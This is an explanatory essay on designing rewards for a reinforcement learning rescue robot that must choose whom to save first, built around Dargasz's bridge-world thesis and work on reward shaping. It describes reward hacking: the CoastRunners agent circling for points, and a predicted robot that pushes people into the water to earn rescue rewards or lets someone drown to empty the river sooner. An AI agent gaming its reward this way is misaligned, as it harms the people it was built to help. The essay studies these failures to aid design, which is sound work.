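# Specifying rewards for agents that must choose whom to rescue

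## People in the water and an agent trained by reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that lead to the most total reward. The designer influences what the agent learns mainly through the reward function, the rule that sets these numbers. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines whose behaviour is morally acceptable, use reinforcement learning to train agents that can help or harm people.

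Rescue is an awkward case for training by reward because when several people are in danger and the agent can reach only one at a time, it has to choose whom to help first. If the designer rewards the agent only once everyone is safe, the reward doesn't specify the order of rescue, and the agent will choose whichever order earns the reward soonest.

### The bridge world

Dargasz (2025) built a small simulated world for a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A robot must carry a package across a narrow bridge from the northern shore of a river to a spot on the southern shore. People wander about and occasionally fall into the water, and the robot can also knock them in by colliding with them on the bridge. Anyone in the water drowns after a short time unless the robot pulls them out.

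The world is a grid of square tiles, each land, water or bridge. In the basic version, the grid is 7 by 7 and holds one bridge and two people. One person crosses the bridge, and the other walks along the lower shore to a dangerous tile and always falls into the river there. A collision on the bridge always sends the person into the river, and anyone in the river drowns after 15 time steps.

A state is a full description of this world at one moment: where the robot is, where each person is, and how much longer anyone in the water can stay afloat. Dargasz hides the last item from the robot in her experiments to make them more realistic, so the robot can see that someone is in the water but not how long they have left. The robot can move in one of four directions, pull someone out, or stand still. Every person in the bridge world, but not the package, is a moral patient, meaning a being whose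 interests count morally for its own sake. Dargasz gives these people no individual features that could affect who should get help first.

The reward function assigns a number to each step from a state $s$, through an action $a$, to a next state $s'$. For the delivery, Dargasz's function gives 1 when the robot reaches the goal tile and 0 otherwise. For rescues, it gives a positive number when a step leads from a state with somebody in the water to one with nobody in it, and 0 otherwise. The rescue reward is a state reward, meaning that it depends on the condition of the river and does not refer to any particular person.

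A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, and the return from step $t$ onwards is the sum

$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step of the episode (one run of the simulation) and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward worth less. Dargasz sets it to 0.9. The reward of the very next step counts in full, and every step of delay multiplies it by 0.9 again. A reward of 1 that comes five steps later is worth about 0.59, and ten steps later about 0.35. That is where the robot's hurry comes from. With a discount factor of 1, the reward would be worth the same whenever it came.

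The robot starts out without knowing which actions lead where. It learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return that will follow each action in each state, written $Q(s,a)$. Training nudges the estimate towards a target $y$, which is the reward $r$ the robot has just received plus the discounted value of its best next action $b$ in the new state $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

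The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the target, $(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Value spreads backwards from the rewarded moment, one step at a time, until states many moves away carry some of it. Early in training the robot acts largely at random, and later it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. If it ends up walking towards a drowning person, it does so because walking that way has led to reward before.

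Dargasz did not want reward alone to settle what the robot ought to do, so her reason-based agent uses rules to choose its obligations and trained networks to carry them out. The design builds on a proposal that Baum, Dargasz, Jahn and colleagues (2024) made in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. The rules are defaults of the form "if this fact holds, this obligation normally follows". If someone is in the water, the robot should normally rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it should normally not push them in. When the robot cannot satisfy both rules, a priority order determines which one it follows. The agent learns the rules and their order from the corrections of a moral judge, which in these experiments is a small program. From those corrections, this agent learned that rescuing takes priority over not pushing. When the agent is obliged to rescue, a network called the rescue policy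 controls the robot. When it is obliged only not to push, another network blocks the moves that would knock someone off the bridge, and the delivery continues. The state reward trains the rescue policy but plays no part in choosing the obligation.

### The nearest person first

When more than one person is in the water, the rescue policy sends the robot to whoever is closest. In the scene Dargasz depicts, the robot is on its way to one person in the river when it collides with another and pushes them in. It then rescues the person it pushed in before the one it set out for.

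She interprets the agent as trying to reach a state in which nobody remains in the water, as quickly as possible, rather than pursuing any specific individual. She finds this unsurprising given the reward she chose. The objective refers to everyone in danger as a group.

The simulated judge applies a different rule, which requires the robot to take the shortest path to whoever fell in first. The agent and the judge therefore both treat rescue as obligatory but differ on what counts as rescuing. Dargasz found a similar mismatch on the bridge. Under the judge's rules, the robot should stay off the bridge while someone else is on it. The network responsible for the bridge had learned only to prevent pushing, because only pushing carried a penalty, so the robot still walked onto occupied bridges.

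The robot goes back for the person it pushed, but its reward contains nothing about who pushed whom. On Dargasz's reading, the robot helps its victim first because a collision leaves the victim close by, and it would help the victim second if the current carried the victim past the other person. Dargasz grants that going back for the victim seems reasonable in the scenario. Someone who knocks a stranger into a river may well owe that stranger help before anybody else.

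The order of rescue may not matter much when there is time to save everybody, but someone can die if the robot chooses the wrong order when time is short. Suppose one person fell in nine steps ago, has six of the 15 steps left, and is four steps from the robot. The robot now knocks in a second person, who lands one step away in the opposite direction. Each pull takes one step.

- Nearest first: the robot has the second person out after two steps and needs five more to reach the first, who has drowned by then.
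- Earliest first: the robot has the first person out after five steps and the second after eleven, well within the second person's 15.

The judge's rule can also fail. If the first person has two steps left and the second has three, the first cannot be saved, and a robot that heads toward that person saves neither.

Because the robot cannot see how long anyone has left, it would struggle to distinguish these cases. It also cannot directly see who fell in first. The rescue policy chooses using only the current positions the robot observes, so it could at best infer the order of falling from those. The judge's rule would therefore be hard for this agent to learn, even with a reward that matched it.

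### Pursuing a person and pursuing a state

"Nobody is in the water" describes the river. It remains true, or remains false, if everyone in the scene trades places with someone else. Stated exactly, let $\sigma$ be any exchange of the people in a scene, and let $\sigma s$ be the state $s$ after that exchange. A reward singles out no individual if

$$R(\sigma s, a, \sigma s') = R(s, a, s')$$

for every $\sigma$. Dargasz's rescue reward meets this condition, because all it checks is whether anyone was in the water before the step and whether anyone is in it after. An agent trained on such a reward may still treat people differently, perhaps because they walk different paths or because training left some accidental preference behind. The reward gives it no incentive to.

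An agent that aims to rescue a particular person, say Anna, cannot fulfil that aim by rescuing Ben instead. The judge's rule picks out one person in each scene, but it does so by a role, "whoever fell in first", which Anna may fill today and Ben tomorrow. A reward for following that rule would also meet the condition above. A designer who complains that an agent ignores individuals should therefore say whether the complaint is about a particular person or about a role such as the earliest to fall.

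Watching one rescue will not tell these agents apart. If Anna is closer than Ben and the robot goes to Anna, it may be pursuing her in particular or taking the shortest route. Swapping the two people and running the scene again shows which. An agent that pursues Anna will now take the longer route, while an agent that takes the shortest route will go to the same place as before and reach Ben.

Another of Dargasz's experiments gives a reason to add a further check. When she moved the tile where people fall in, which had been on the lower shore, to one of the bridges, the trained rescue policy kept heading for the old place until she replaced it with a newly trained one. An agent that seems to be heading for the nearest person may only be repeating a route it knows.

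In this example, two spots in the water, west and east, are six steps apart. The robot starts two steps from the western spot and four from the eastern one. The table shows whom each of four agents would rescue first.

| Scene | Pursues Anna | Nearest first | Earliest to fall first | Always goes west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna west, Ben east, Anna fell first | Anna | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| Same, with Anna and Ben swapped | Anna | Ben | Anna | Ben |
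| As in the top row, but Ben fell first | Anna | Anna | Ben | Anna |
| As in the top row, but the robot starts two steps from the east | Anna | Ben | Anna | Anna |

The top row alone can't distinguish the four agents, because they all do the same thing in it. Across all four scenes, each agent makes a different set of choices. If both people have only just fallen in, 15 steps are enough to save both in either order, so the scenes measure whom the robot saves first without forcing it to abandon anyone. A serious test would repeat the scenes across many positions.

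To respond to the swap, the agent must be able to tell Anna from Ben. If its observation records only that some person occupies a tile, the scene looks the same before and after the swap, so a policy that always takes the same action on the same observation will act the same way in both cases. Dargasz's simulation can list people's positions in a fixed order, which gives each person a separate slot, but an agent trained on the state reward has little to gain from learning whose slot is whose.

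Dargasz suggests that one might prefer an agent that can distinguish between drowning individuals. As a first step, the agent could learn a new default rule that specifies which person, or more generally which moral patient, it ought to rescue first. She leaves this as a proposal. The rule alone would not be enough, because the rescue policy in her experiments has learned to get everyone out of the river. Given an obligation to save Anna, that policy would still steer towards whoever is closest, so it would also have to be trained to accept a target.

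The evidence for nearest-first behaviour is thin. It comes from a master's thesis with one implementation on a small grid. Dargasz illustrates the behaviour with a scene but does not report how often the robot chose the nearer of two people over repeated trials. Her basic world also contains only two people, and in that case rescuing the nearest first is also the quickest way to rescue both. The scene therefore cannot show whether the agent learned to clear the river efficiently or merely to go to whoever is closest. With three or more people, the quickest order can differ from nearest first. Nearest-first behaviour is, however, what one would predict from the reward.

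The same group has since taken the reason-based approach further. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), including Dargasz and Baum, present an architecture that combines neural networks with explicit reasons. Even with a better architecture for choosing obligations, whom a robot goes to first depends on how its designers trained the part that carries out the rescue. A rescue policy trained on the same state reward would probably go to the nearest person again.

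## Choosing what the reward pays for

Dargasz's robot goes to the nearest person first because that is the quickest way to get the single reward her function gives for rescues. A designer who wants different behaviour can start by changing what the function rewards. It can reward an empty river, each person the robot pulls out, or each identified person separately. These options lead to much the same behaviour in a calm scene with two people, but to different behaviour when people can drown or when the robot can put people into the water.

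### Three reward functions

Let $W(s)$ be the set of people in the water in state $s$, and let $P$ be the set of people the robot pulls out during the step from $s$ to $s'$. Each reward here is 1, though any positive number would work.

A state reward pays when the water becomes empty:

$$R_{\text{state}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } W(s) \neq \emptyset \text{ and } W(s') = \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

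A per-rescue reward pays for every rescue, whoever the person is:

$$R_{\text{rescue}}(s,a,s') = |P|$$

A per-person reward keeps a separate account for each person $i$, or for each class of moral patient, such as people and animals:

$$R_i(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \in P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent then receives the whole list $(R_1, \dots, R_n)$ after each step instead of a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains agents on such lists. Dargasz explains that in most methods the designer picks a function, often a weighted sum, that turns the list into one number, and then uses an ordinary learning algorithm. The alternative is to look for every policy that would be best under some way of combining the entries, and then choose among them.

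If the designer adds the accounts with equal weights, the total is $|P|$, and the per-person reward reduces to the per-rescue reward. Separate accounts change the agent's behaviour only if somebody weights them unequally, which is a decision about priorities.

Like the state reward, the per-rescue reward stays the same when the people in a scene trade places. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) offers eight checks for finding flaws in a reward function. One is to look for missing attributes, which are outcomes the designer cares about but the reward function leaves out. The agent has no incentive to account for these outcomes. Both rewards fail this check when the designer cares who comes out of the water first.

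### Two people, two distances

Suppose Anna is in the water two steps west of the robot and Ben is five steps east. Nobody is about to drown, and the robot pulls each person out on arrival. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward that arrives after $k$ steps is multiplied by $0.9^k$. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not simulated. Dargasz's return discounts by one step less, which would make every figure about 11 percent larger without changing any of the comparisons.

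If the robot starts with Anna, it rescues her at step 2. It then walks back past its starting point and reaches Ben seven steps later, at step 9. If it starts with Ben, it rescues him at step 5 and Anna at step 12.

- The state reward pays $0.9^9 = 0.387$ for starting with Anna and $0.9^{12} = 0.282$ for starting with Ben.
- The per-rescue reward pays $0.9^2 + 0.9^9 = 1.197$ for starting with Anna and $0.9^5 + 0.9^{12} = 0.873$ for starting with Ben.

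Under both rewards, starting with Anna gives about $1/0.9^3 \approx 1.37$ times the return of starting with Ben, because it brings both the first and last rescues forward by three steps. So if a designer switches from the state reward to the per-rescue reward because the robot ignores individuals, the robot will still go to the nearest person. If Anna and Ben trade places, it will start with Ben.

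With a third person, the two rewards can favour different rescue orders. Suppose Anna is two steps to the west, as before, and Ben and Carla are three and four steps to the east. Starting with Anna clears the river at step 8, and starting with the pair clears it at step 10, so the state reward is higher for starting with Anna. The per-rescue reward is 1.719 for starting with Anna and 1.734 for starting with the pair, because two early rescues outweigh one that is slightly earlier. Under the per-rescue reward, the robot may therefore pass up the nearest person for a group. Under the state reward, the size of a group matters only through the time it takes to pull everyone out, so clearing the river of ten people brings no more reward than clearing it of one.

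Of the three rewards, only the per-person reward shows the conflict between the people to be rescued. In the scene with two people, starting with Anna earns 0.810 on her account and 0.387 on Ben's, while starting with Ben earns 0.282 on her account and 0.590 on his. Each person does better if the robot comes to them first. An agent that learns from a single number never has to resolve this conflict, because the designer has already done so by adding the accounts together.

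### A drowning can count as a success

Now suppose Ben will drown at step 8 and Anna at step 15. The robot can still save both if it goes to Ben first, since it reaches him at step 5 and Anna at step 12. If it goes to Anna first, it reaches Ben at step 9, one step too late.

One check that Knox and colleagues propose is to take two courses of events that people would rank the same way and see whether the reward function ranks them that way too. Almost everyone would agree that saving both Anna and Ben is better than saving only Anna. The table shows the reward for each plan under several reward functions.

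| Plan | State reward, formula read literally | Paid only if everyone is rescued | Per-rescue reward, discount 0.9 | Per-rescue reward, discount 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben first, both live | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.873 | 0.396 |
| Anna first, Ben drowns | 0.430 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.640 |
| Do nothing, both drown | 0.206 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column comes from the formula in Dargasz's thesis, which depends only on whether anyone is on a water tile before and after the step. Her simulation moves people who drown to a position off the map, so a drowning that empties the river also satisfies the formula. As written, the formula gives a reward of 0.430 for letting Ben drown at step 8 and only 0.282 for saving both people at step 12. The robot even gets 0.206 for standing still until both have drowned.

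This flaw would do no harm with only one person in the water. The robot can only rescue someone before they drown, so a rescue always empties the river sooner and earns a higher reward. The flaw does harm when there are at least two victims, because a death can then be the quicker way to empty the river.

Her program does not seem to have worked this way. In words, Dargasz describes the reward as one for reaching a state in which all persons have been rescued, and an earlier formula in the thesis gives 1 "if all persons are rescued". Her test results fit that description better than the literal formula. She started the robot 1,000 times in a state with somebody already in the water and gave anyone in the water a 10 percent chance of drowning at each step. The rescue rewards added up to 761. When she raised the chance to 30 percent, they added up to 413, and she reads both totals as counts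 of successful rescues. If drownings had also earned the reward, both totals should have been close to 1,000, because nobody is left in the water whether people are rescued or drown.

A reward given only if everyone is rescued puts the two plans in the right order, with 0.282 for saving both people and 0 for losing Ben. The designer has to keep a record of who has drowned, because the simulation uses the same off-map position for people who have drowned and those who have finished their walk and left.

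An all-or-nothing reward has a serious defect of its own, because it gives the robot no incentive to save anyone once one person has died. Suppose Ben has already drowned and Anna has seven steps left. The robot gets no reward whether it saves Anna or not, so it has no reason to move, and in training it would learn nothing useful from such situations. These are among the situations a rescue robot is most likely to face, since help often arrives too late for somebody.

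A softer rule gives a reward whenever the step that empties the river is a rescue, whatever happened before. The robot then earns a reward again for saving Anna after Ben's death, but it also has an even worse option while Ben is alive. It can walk to Anna, stand next to her until Ben drowns at step 8, and pull her out at step 9, leaving her in the water for seven extra steps. This earns $0.9^9 = 0.387$, while saving both still earns only 0.282.

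The per-rescue reward avoids these problems because it gives a reward for each person who comes out alive and nothing for a death. At a discount factor of 0.9, it ranks the two plans correctly by a small margin: saving Ben at step 5 and Anna at step 12 has a return of 0.873, while saving only Anna, at step 2, has a return of 0.810. At 0.8, the returns are 0.396 for saving both and 0.640 for saving only Anna, so the robot gets a higher return by letting Ben drown. The two plans have equal returns at a discount factor of about 0.887.

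That is uncomfortably close to 0.9, the discount factor Dargasz used in her experiments. She chose her training settings for stability and efficient learning, as people normally do. For the delivery task she suggests a factor nearer to 1, such as 0.99, again for technical reasons. At 0.99, saving both people earns 1.837 under the per-rescue reward and saving only Anna earns 0.980, a wide margin. A designer who treats the discount factor purely as a training setting may therefore decide, without noticing, how many people the robot rescues.

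Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning implicitly builds a crude act utilitarianism into machines, because the agent judges each action by how much of some good it will produce in the long run and chooses the one that will produce the most. She links this to problems such as reward hacking, which moral philosophers would recognise from old objections to utilitarianism. The rescue example only partly supports her comparison. The robot does maximise, but at a discount factor of 0.8 its goal is one that few utilitarians would accept, since a life saved at step 12 counts for about a tenth of a life saved at step 2. A utilitarian who simply counted survivors would go to Ben first at any discount factor.

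### Paying the robot to make victims

Dargasz considered a reward for each rescue but decided against it. She calls it plausible at first sight, but expects it would likely teach the rescue policy to push people into the water to create more rescues. This is a prediction, not an experimental result. The robot would still seem to be doing its duty, because it would hurry to pull out everyone in the river.

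Such behaviour is called reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something the designer did not want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known early case in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

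People who can fall into a river resemble those targets, and the robot doesn't even have to wait for them to reappear. Suppose the river is empty and someone is standing next to the robot on the bridge. If the robot pushes them in at step 1 and pulls them out at step 2, a per-rescue reward pays 0.81. If people keep crossing, and the robot can repeat this every four steps without end, the payments add up to

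$$0.9^2 + 0.9^6 + 0.9^{10} + \dots = \frac{0.81}{1 - 0.9^4} \approx 2.36$$

This is almost twice the 1.197 that it could earn by rescuing Anna and Ben.

The state reward also gives the agent 2.36. Each push turns an empty river into an occupied one, and each rescue empties it again, which is the change that the state reward rewards. It therefore removes the incentive to create victims only in some situations, depending on whether somebody is already in the water.

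Suppose Ben is in the water five steps away and Anna is standing next to the robot on the bridge. If the robot goes straight to Ben, it receives 0.590 under either reward. If it first pushes Anna in and pulls her out, delaying Ben's rescue by two steps, the per-rescue reward gives it $0.9^2 + 0.9^7 = 1.288$, more than twice as much, so it gains by creating another victim while someone is already in danger. The state reward gives it only $0.9^7 = 0.478$, because the push delays the moment when the river is empty.

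This explains why the state reward works in Dargasz's agent even though it would be unsafe on its own. Her rescue policy takes control only when somebody is already in the water, so it can't push the first person in. It also can't repeatedly push people in and rescue them during a training run, because each run ends once the robot has rescued everybody. The policy may still have learned that pushing is worthwhile when the river is empty, since training runs can start that way, but the agent's design keeps this from affecting its behaviour.

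The same design would offer little protection with a per-rescue reward. As soon as one person fell in, the rescue policy would take over, and it could earn more reward by pushing others in. The agent puts rescuing above not pushing and treats whatever move the rescue policy chooses as the way to carry out a rescue, so its rules would permit every push. Dargasz concludes more generally that an agent with sound reasons can still behave terribly if it has learned the wrong idea of what fulfilling them involves.

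### Charging for pushes

An obvious remedy is to penalize the robot for pushing. The simplest reward function in Dargasz's thesis gives the robot 1 when everyone has been rescued and takes away 1 when it pushes someone into the water. Pushing a person into an empty river at step 1 and pulling them out at step 2 then earns $-0.9 + 0.81 = -0.09$. The total is negative because the penalty comes before the reward and so is discounted less. When the rescue comes one step after the push, any penalty above 0.9 makes the total negative.

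One of Dargasz's experiments suggests that such a penalty can work. For comparison with the reason-based agent, she trained an agent on a single reward that combined a reward for the delivery, the state reward for rescues and a penalty of 1 per push, with extra weight on the moral part. Over 1,000 test runs, the agent pushed nobody, and it earned the rescue reward in all 874 runs in which somebody ended up in the water. When a person on the bridge stood between it and someone in the river, it waited one step for the person on the bridge to move. Waiting one step lowers the value of a rescue by a tenth, far less than the penalty for a push.

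In that experiment the robot could wait, but the penalty is harder to set when it can't. Suppose again that Ben is five steps away in the water and Anna is in the way on the bridge, but that Ben will drown if the robot waits for her to pass. The robot could push Anna in at step 1, reach Ben at step 5, and be back for Anna at step 9, well before she would drown, so both would live. Dargasz's simulated judge ranks rescuing above not pushing, so by its ranking the robot should push Anna.

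Under the state reward, the robot would earn $0.9^9 = 0.387$ for this, minus 0.9 times the charge, which is better than doing nothing only if the charge is below 0.43. But the charge must be above 0.9 to stop the robot from pushing people into an empty river to gain reward, so no single charge does both. Under the per-rescue reward, the two rescues are worth 0.978 together, so a charge between 0.9 and about 1.09 would do both in this scene. If Ben were eight steps away instead of five, no charge would do both under that reward either.

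If the designer thinks that a robot should never push anyone, a large penalty is the right choice. Either way, in choosing the size of the penalty, the designer decides a moral question as well as closing a loophole. The penalty also closes only the loophole that the designer thought of. A robot would incur no penalty for blocking the bridge so that people take the dangerous path along the shore, or for waiting where people tend to fall.

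### What shaping can and cannot repair

Some rewards that lead agents astray are added only to speed up learning. A robot that moves at random will seldom rescue a drowning person, so early in training it rarely receives a reward. Designers often add small rewards as hints, for example for each step towards somebody in the water. This is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 used it, for example to reward staying close to the centre of the lane or passing other vehicles. They advise designers to reward what the agent should achieve and to be wary of rewarding how it does so.

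An agent can collect hints for their own sake. A robot that earns a bonus for each step towards Ben, and loses nothing for stepping back, can keep collecting bonuses by pacing to and fro in front of him. Somebody in the water may drown during such a delay. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that bonuses available at every step may favour longer runs and so delay the end of the task. A bonus that the agent can earn only once avoids this accumulation, although it may still change which course of action earns the most reward.

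In 1999 a form of shaping appeared that rules out such profits. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to hints that lacked this form. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. The hint for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

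$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A robot that steps towards Ben gains potential, and if it steps back it has to return what it gained. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism in just this way: each transition subtracts the potential that the one before it added. Over a run of $T$ steps almost everything cancels, because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

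$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A natural potential for the river is minus the number of people in the water, so an empty river has potential 0. When the robot pushes someone in, the hint is $0.9 \times (-1) - 0 = -0.9$. When it pulls them out on the next step, the hint is $0 - (-1) = 1$, which is worth 0.9 after one step of discounting. The discounted hints sum to zero over the cycle, so the hints themselves give the robot no reason to push anyone.

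This guarantee is narrower than it may sound. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps in a cycle can still carry a positive hint, as the rescue does here. What the theorem rules out is that hints make a cycle profitable relative to the original objective. The effect on the agent's estimates is simple. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return that the agent can get after action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to

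$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted amount depends on the state and not on the action, so the same action is best before and after. Shaping therefore also preserves any flaws in the original objective. If the underlying reward is the state reward, which rewards pushing someone into an empty river and pulling them out, the robot will still gain reward by doing so after the designer adds potential-based shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

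Potential-based hints also can't replace the reward for rescues, because they can add up to the same total whether a person is rescued or drowns. Suppose Ben is the only person in the water, so the potential starts at $-1$. Whether the robot rescues him or he drowns, the river ends up empty, the potential becomes 0, and the hints add up to $0 - (-1) = 1$. The total is the same if Ben is counted as lost for ever when he drowns. The potential then stays at $-1$ after his death, so the robot receives a hint of $0.9 \times (-1) - (-1) = 0.1$ at every step from the start, and the discounted hints add up to 1 over an endless run.

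*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) contains the same result for an agent that must reach a goal and dies if it steps into lava. Runs that end in death and runs that end at the goal earn the same total from shaping, and only the task reward differs between them. The paper also shows how shaping rewards can mislead an agent that is still learning. Shaping needs a potential of 0 at the end of every run, including those that end in death. If the potential rises from a negative number towards 0 as the agent nears its goal, death brings an immediate gain. In one of the paper's examples, an agent halfway to the goal gets at most 0.12 for a step forward and 0.5 for a step into the lava. An agent that carries on collects the rest later, so the totals even out over the whole run, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this.

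The same problem could arise in the river example. Suppose the potential is minus the distance between the robot and Ben, and a training run ends when he drowns. On that step, the robot gets a shaping reward equal to the remaining distance. The total shaping reward over the run is the same as if the robot had reached him, but until it has made some rescues and received the reward for them, a drowning looks like a good outcome to it.

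Designers who keep separate rewards for Anna and Ben can also use potential-based shaping. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion et al., 2017) extends it to rewards with one entry per objective. Shaping rewards added to Ben's entry could then guide the robot to Ben without implying that reaching Anna would be just as good. Any reason to prefer Ben would still have to come from how the designer weighs the two entries.

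### A cost for each step in the water

The incentive to make victims arises because the robot has something to gain from a rescue. A designer can remove the gain and let the robot pay for danger. In this version it pays 1 for each person for each step they spend in the water, and a penalty $K$ for every drowning. Without discounting, the total cost of a run is

$$\sum_{t} |W(s_t)| + K \times (\text{number of people who drown})$$

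and the robot learns to keep that cost low. Pushing someone in always adds to it, even if the robot pulls them out again straight away, so there is no profit in creating victims. The robot still has every reason to hurry, and it has a reason to save Anna after Ben has died, because her remaining time in the water costs something and so would her death.

With no deadlines, the robot would again start with the nearest person, Anna, because that costs $2 + 9 = 11$, while starting with Ben costs $5 + 12 = 17$. If Ben will drown at step 8 and Anna at step 15 unless rescued, going to Ben first saves both and still costs 17. Going to Anna first costs 2 for her, 8 for Ben and the penalty $K$ for his death, or $10 + K$ in total. The robot therefore saves both only if $K$ is greater than 7. Without a penalty, it would let Ben drown, because a dead person no longer adds to the cost.

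Discounting raises the threshold, because it shrinks a penalty at step 8 more than it shrinks the first few steps of waiting. $K$ must be above about 7.7 at a discount factor of 0.9, and above about 9.8 at 0.8. The designer can simply raise $K$, whereas the per-rescue reward at 0.8 has no such number to raise. A safe value is easy to find when there is no discounting and anyone not rescued drowns after 15 steps. Waiting adds at most 15 per person to the total, so with $n$ people a penalty above $15n$ ensures that a plan with fewer deaths always scores better than one with more. For Anna and Ben, any penalty above 30 is enough.

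All of this assumes that the outcome of each plan is certain. Suppose that Ben drowns at step 8 with probability $p$ and otherwise lasts just long enough for the robot to reach him at step 9. Going to Anna first now costs 11 if he lasts and $10 + K$ if he doesn't, on average $11 + p(K - 1)$. Going to Ben first still costs 17. The robot will gamble on Ben's life whenever

$$p < \frac{6}{K - 1}$$

With $K$ at 31, which was more than enough when outcomes were certain, the robot accepts any risk to Ben below 20 percent to spare the two of them a total of six steps of waiting. Lowering that threshold to 10 percent requires a $K$ of 61, and lowering it to 1 percent requires 601. Knox and colleagues recommend calculating such indifference points and comparing them with the risks that people would accept. Most people would probably find a threshold of 20 percent outrageous, but the designer would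 not see it by looking at the reward function alone.

With a penalty for each step, it also matters when a training run ends. Dargasz trained a robot on a combined reward, and in one world it stood one step from where it had to deliver its package while somebody was in the water but not at risk of drowning. The robot walked around the delivery tile instead of stepping on it. She thinks this was probably because a delivery ended the training run, and with it any chance of the rescue reward. If the reward penalized time in the water, ending the run on delivery would push the robot the other way, because it could stop the penalty from growing by delivering the package while people were still in the river. Under this reward, a training run has to continue after the delivery until nobody is in the water, and the robot has to receive the full penalty for a drowning even when the drowning ends the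 run.

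## Deciding who may be put first

A reward that subtracts $K$ for every drowning contains a moral ranking. The robot would lose $2K$ for two deaths and $K$ for one, so if it can save either a pair or a single person, it will save the pair. Most people would probably want it to. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether they are right, and a designer who writes such a reward takes a side, knowingly or not.

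Suppose Anna is holding on to a post on the west side of the river, while Ben and Carla are holding on to one log on the east side. The two places are equally far from the robot, all three people can hold on equally long, and the robot can reach only one place in time. It can pull Ben and Carla out together. Nobody knows anything else about the three people.

### Are people interchangeable?

The per-rescue reward gives 1 for each of the three, and only the total affects what the robot learns, so Anna's life counts only as an amount added to that total. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected on similar grounds to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. He wrote that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone may sensibly accept pain today for a larger benefit next year, because the same person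 gets both. But if the robot leaves Anna and saves the other two, their survival does not compensate her for her death.

Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles* (2015), grants that some forms of utilitarianism deserve this criticism. He imagines Connie, who has enough antidote to save one of two poisoned people. She works out that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a 20-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake, because the largest total is the only thing she wants for its own sake and she sees the two people as interchangeable ways of getting it.

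His remedy changes what the utilitarian values but not how she adds up welfare. In his view, which he calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism, each person's welfare is a separate good that deserves its own desire. Someone with such desires would feel torn between the two victims. She would still help the larger number when the numbers differed. But she would regret the loss for the sake of the person she left, whereas an investor who spends 5 dollars to earn 10 has nothing comparable to regret.

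The philosopher Seth Lazar has called Chappell's target a straw man. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes him as arguing that aggregate welfare just is the welfare of all the individuals taken together, so anyone who values the aggregate for its own sake values the individuals too. An example in *Value Receptacles* seems to answer this. Someone choosing between a massage for the left foot and one for the right may not care which they get if both would be equally pleasant. The pleasure in the left foot is part of the person's total pleasure, yet it matters only as a contribution to that total. Connie treats each person's welfare the same way, as mattering only for what it adds to the aggregate.

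A more practical objection for a designer is that Chappell's correction may not change what the robot does. With equal weights, a robot that keeps an account for each person will leave Anna, just as a robot with a single total would. Chappell could accept this, since he is defending an attitude and says critics may still dispute whom utilitarians choose to help. In *Separate people have independent value* (2025), he goes further and argues that a view fully respects the separateness of persons only if it treats five terrible deaths as five times as bad as one.

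The complaint that a robot treats people as interchangeable can therefore be about its attitude or about whom it saves. Equal weights on separate accounts won't give a neural network the attitude that Connie lacks, but they do leave a record of what each person stood to lose, which somebody can inspect afterwards. Anyone who objects to the robot leaving Anna has to argue about numbers.

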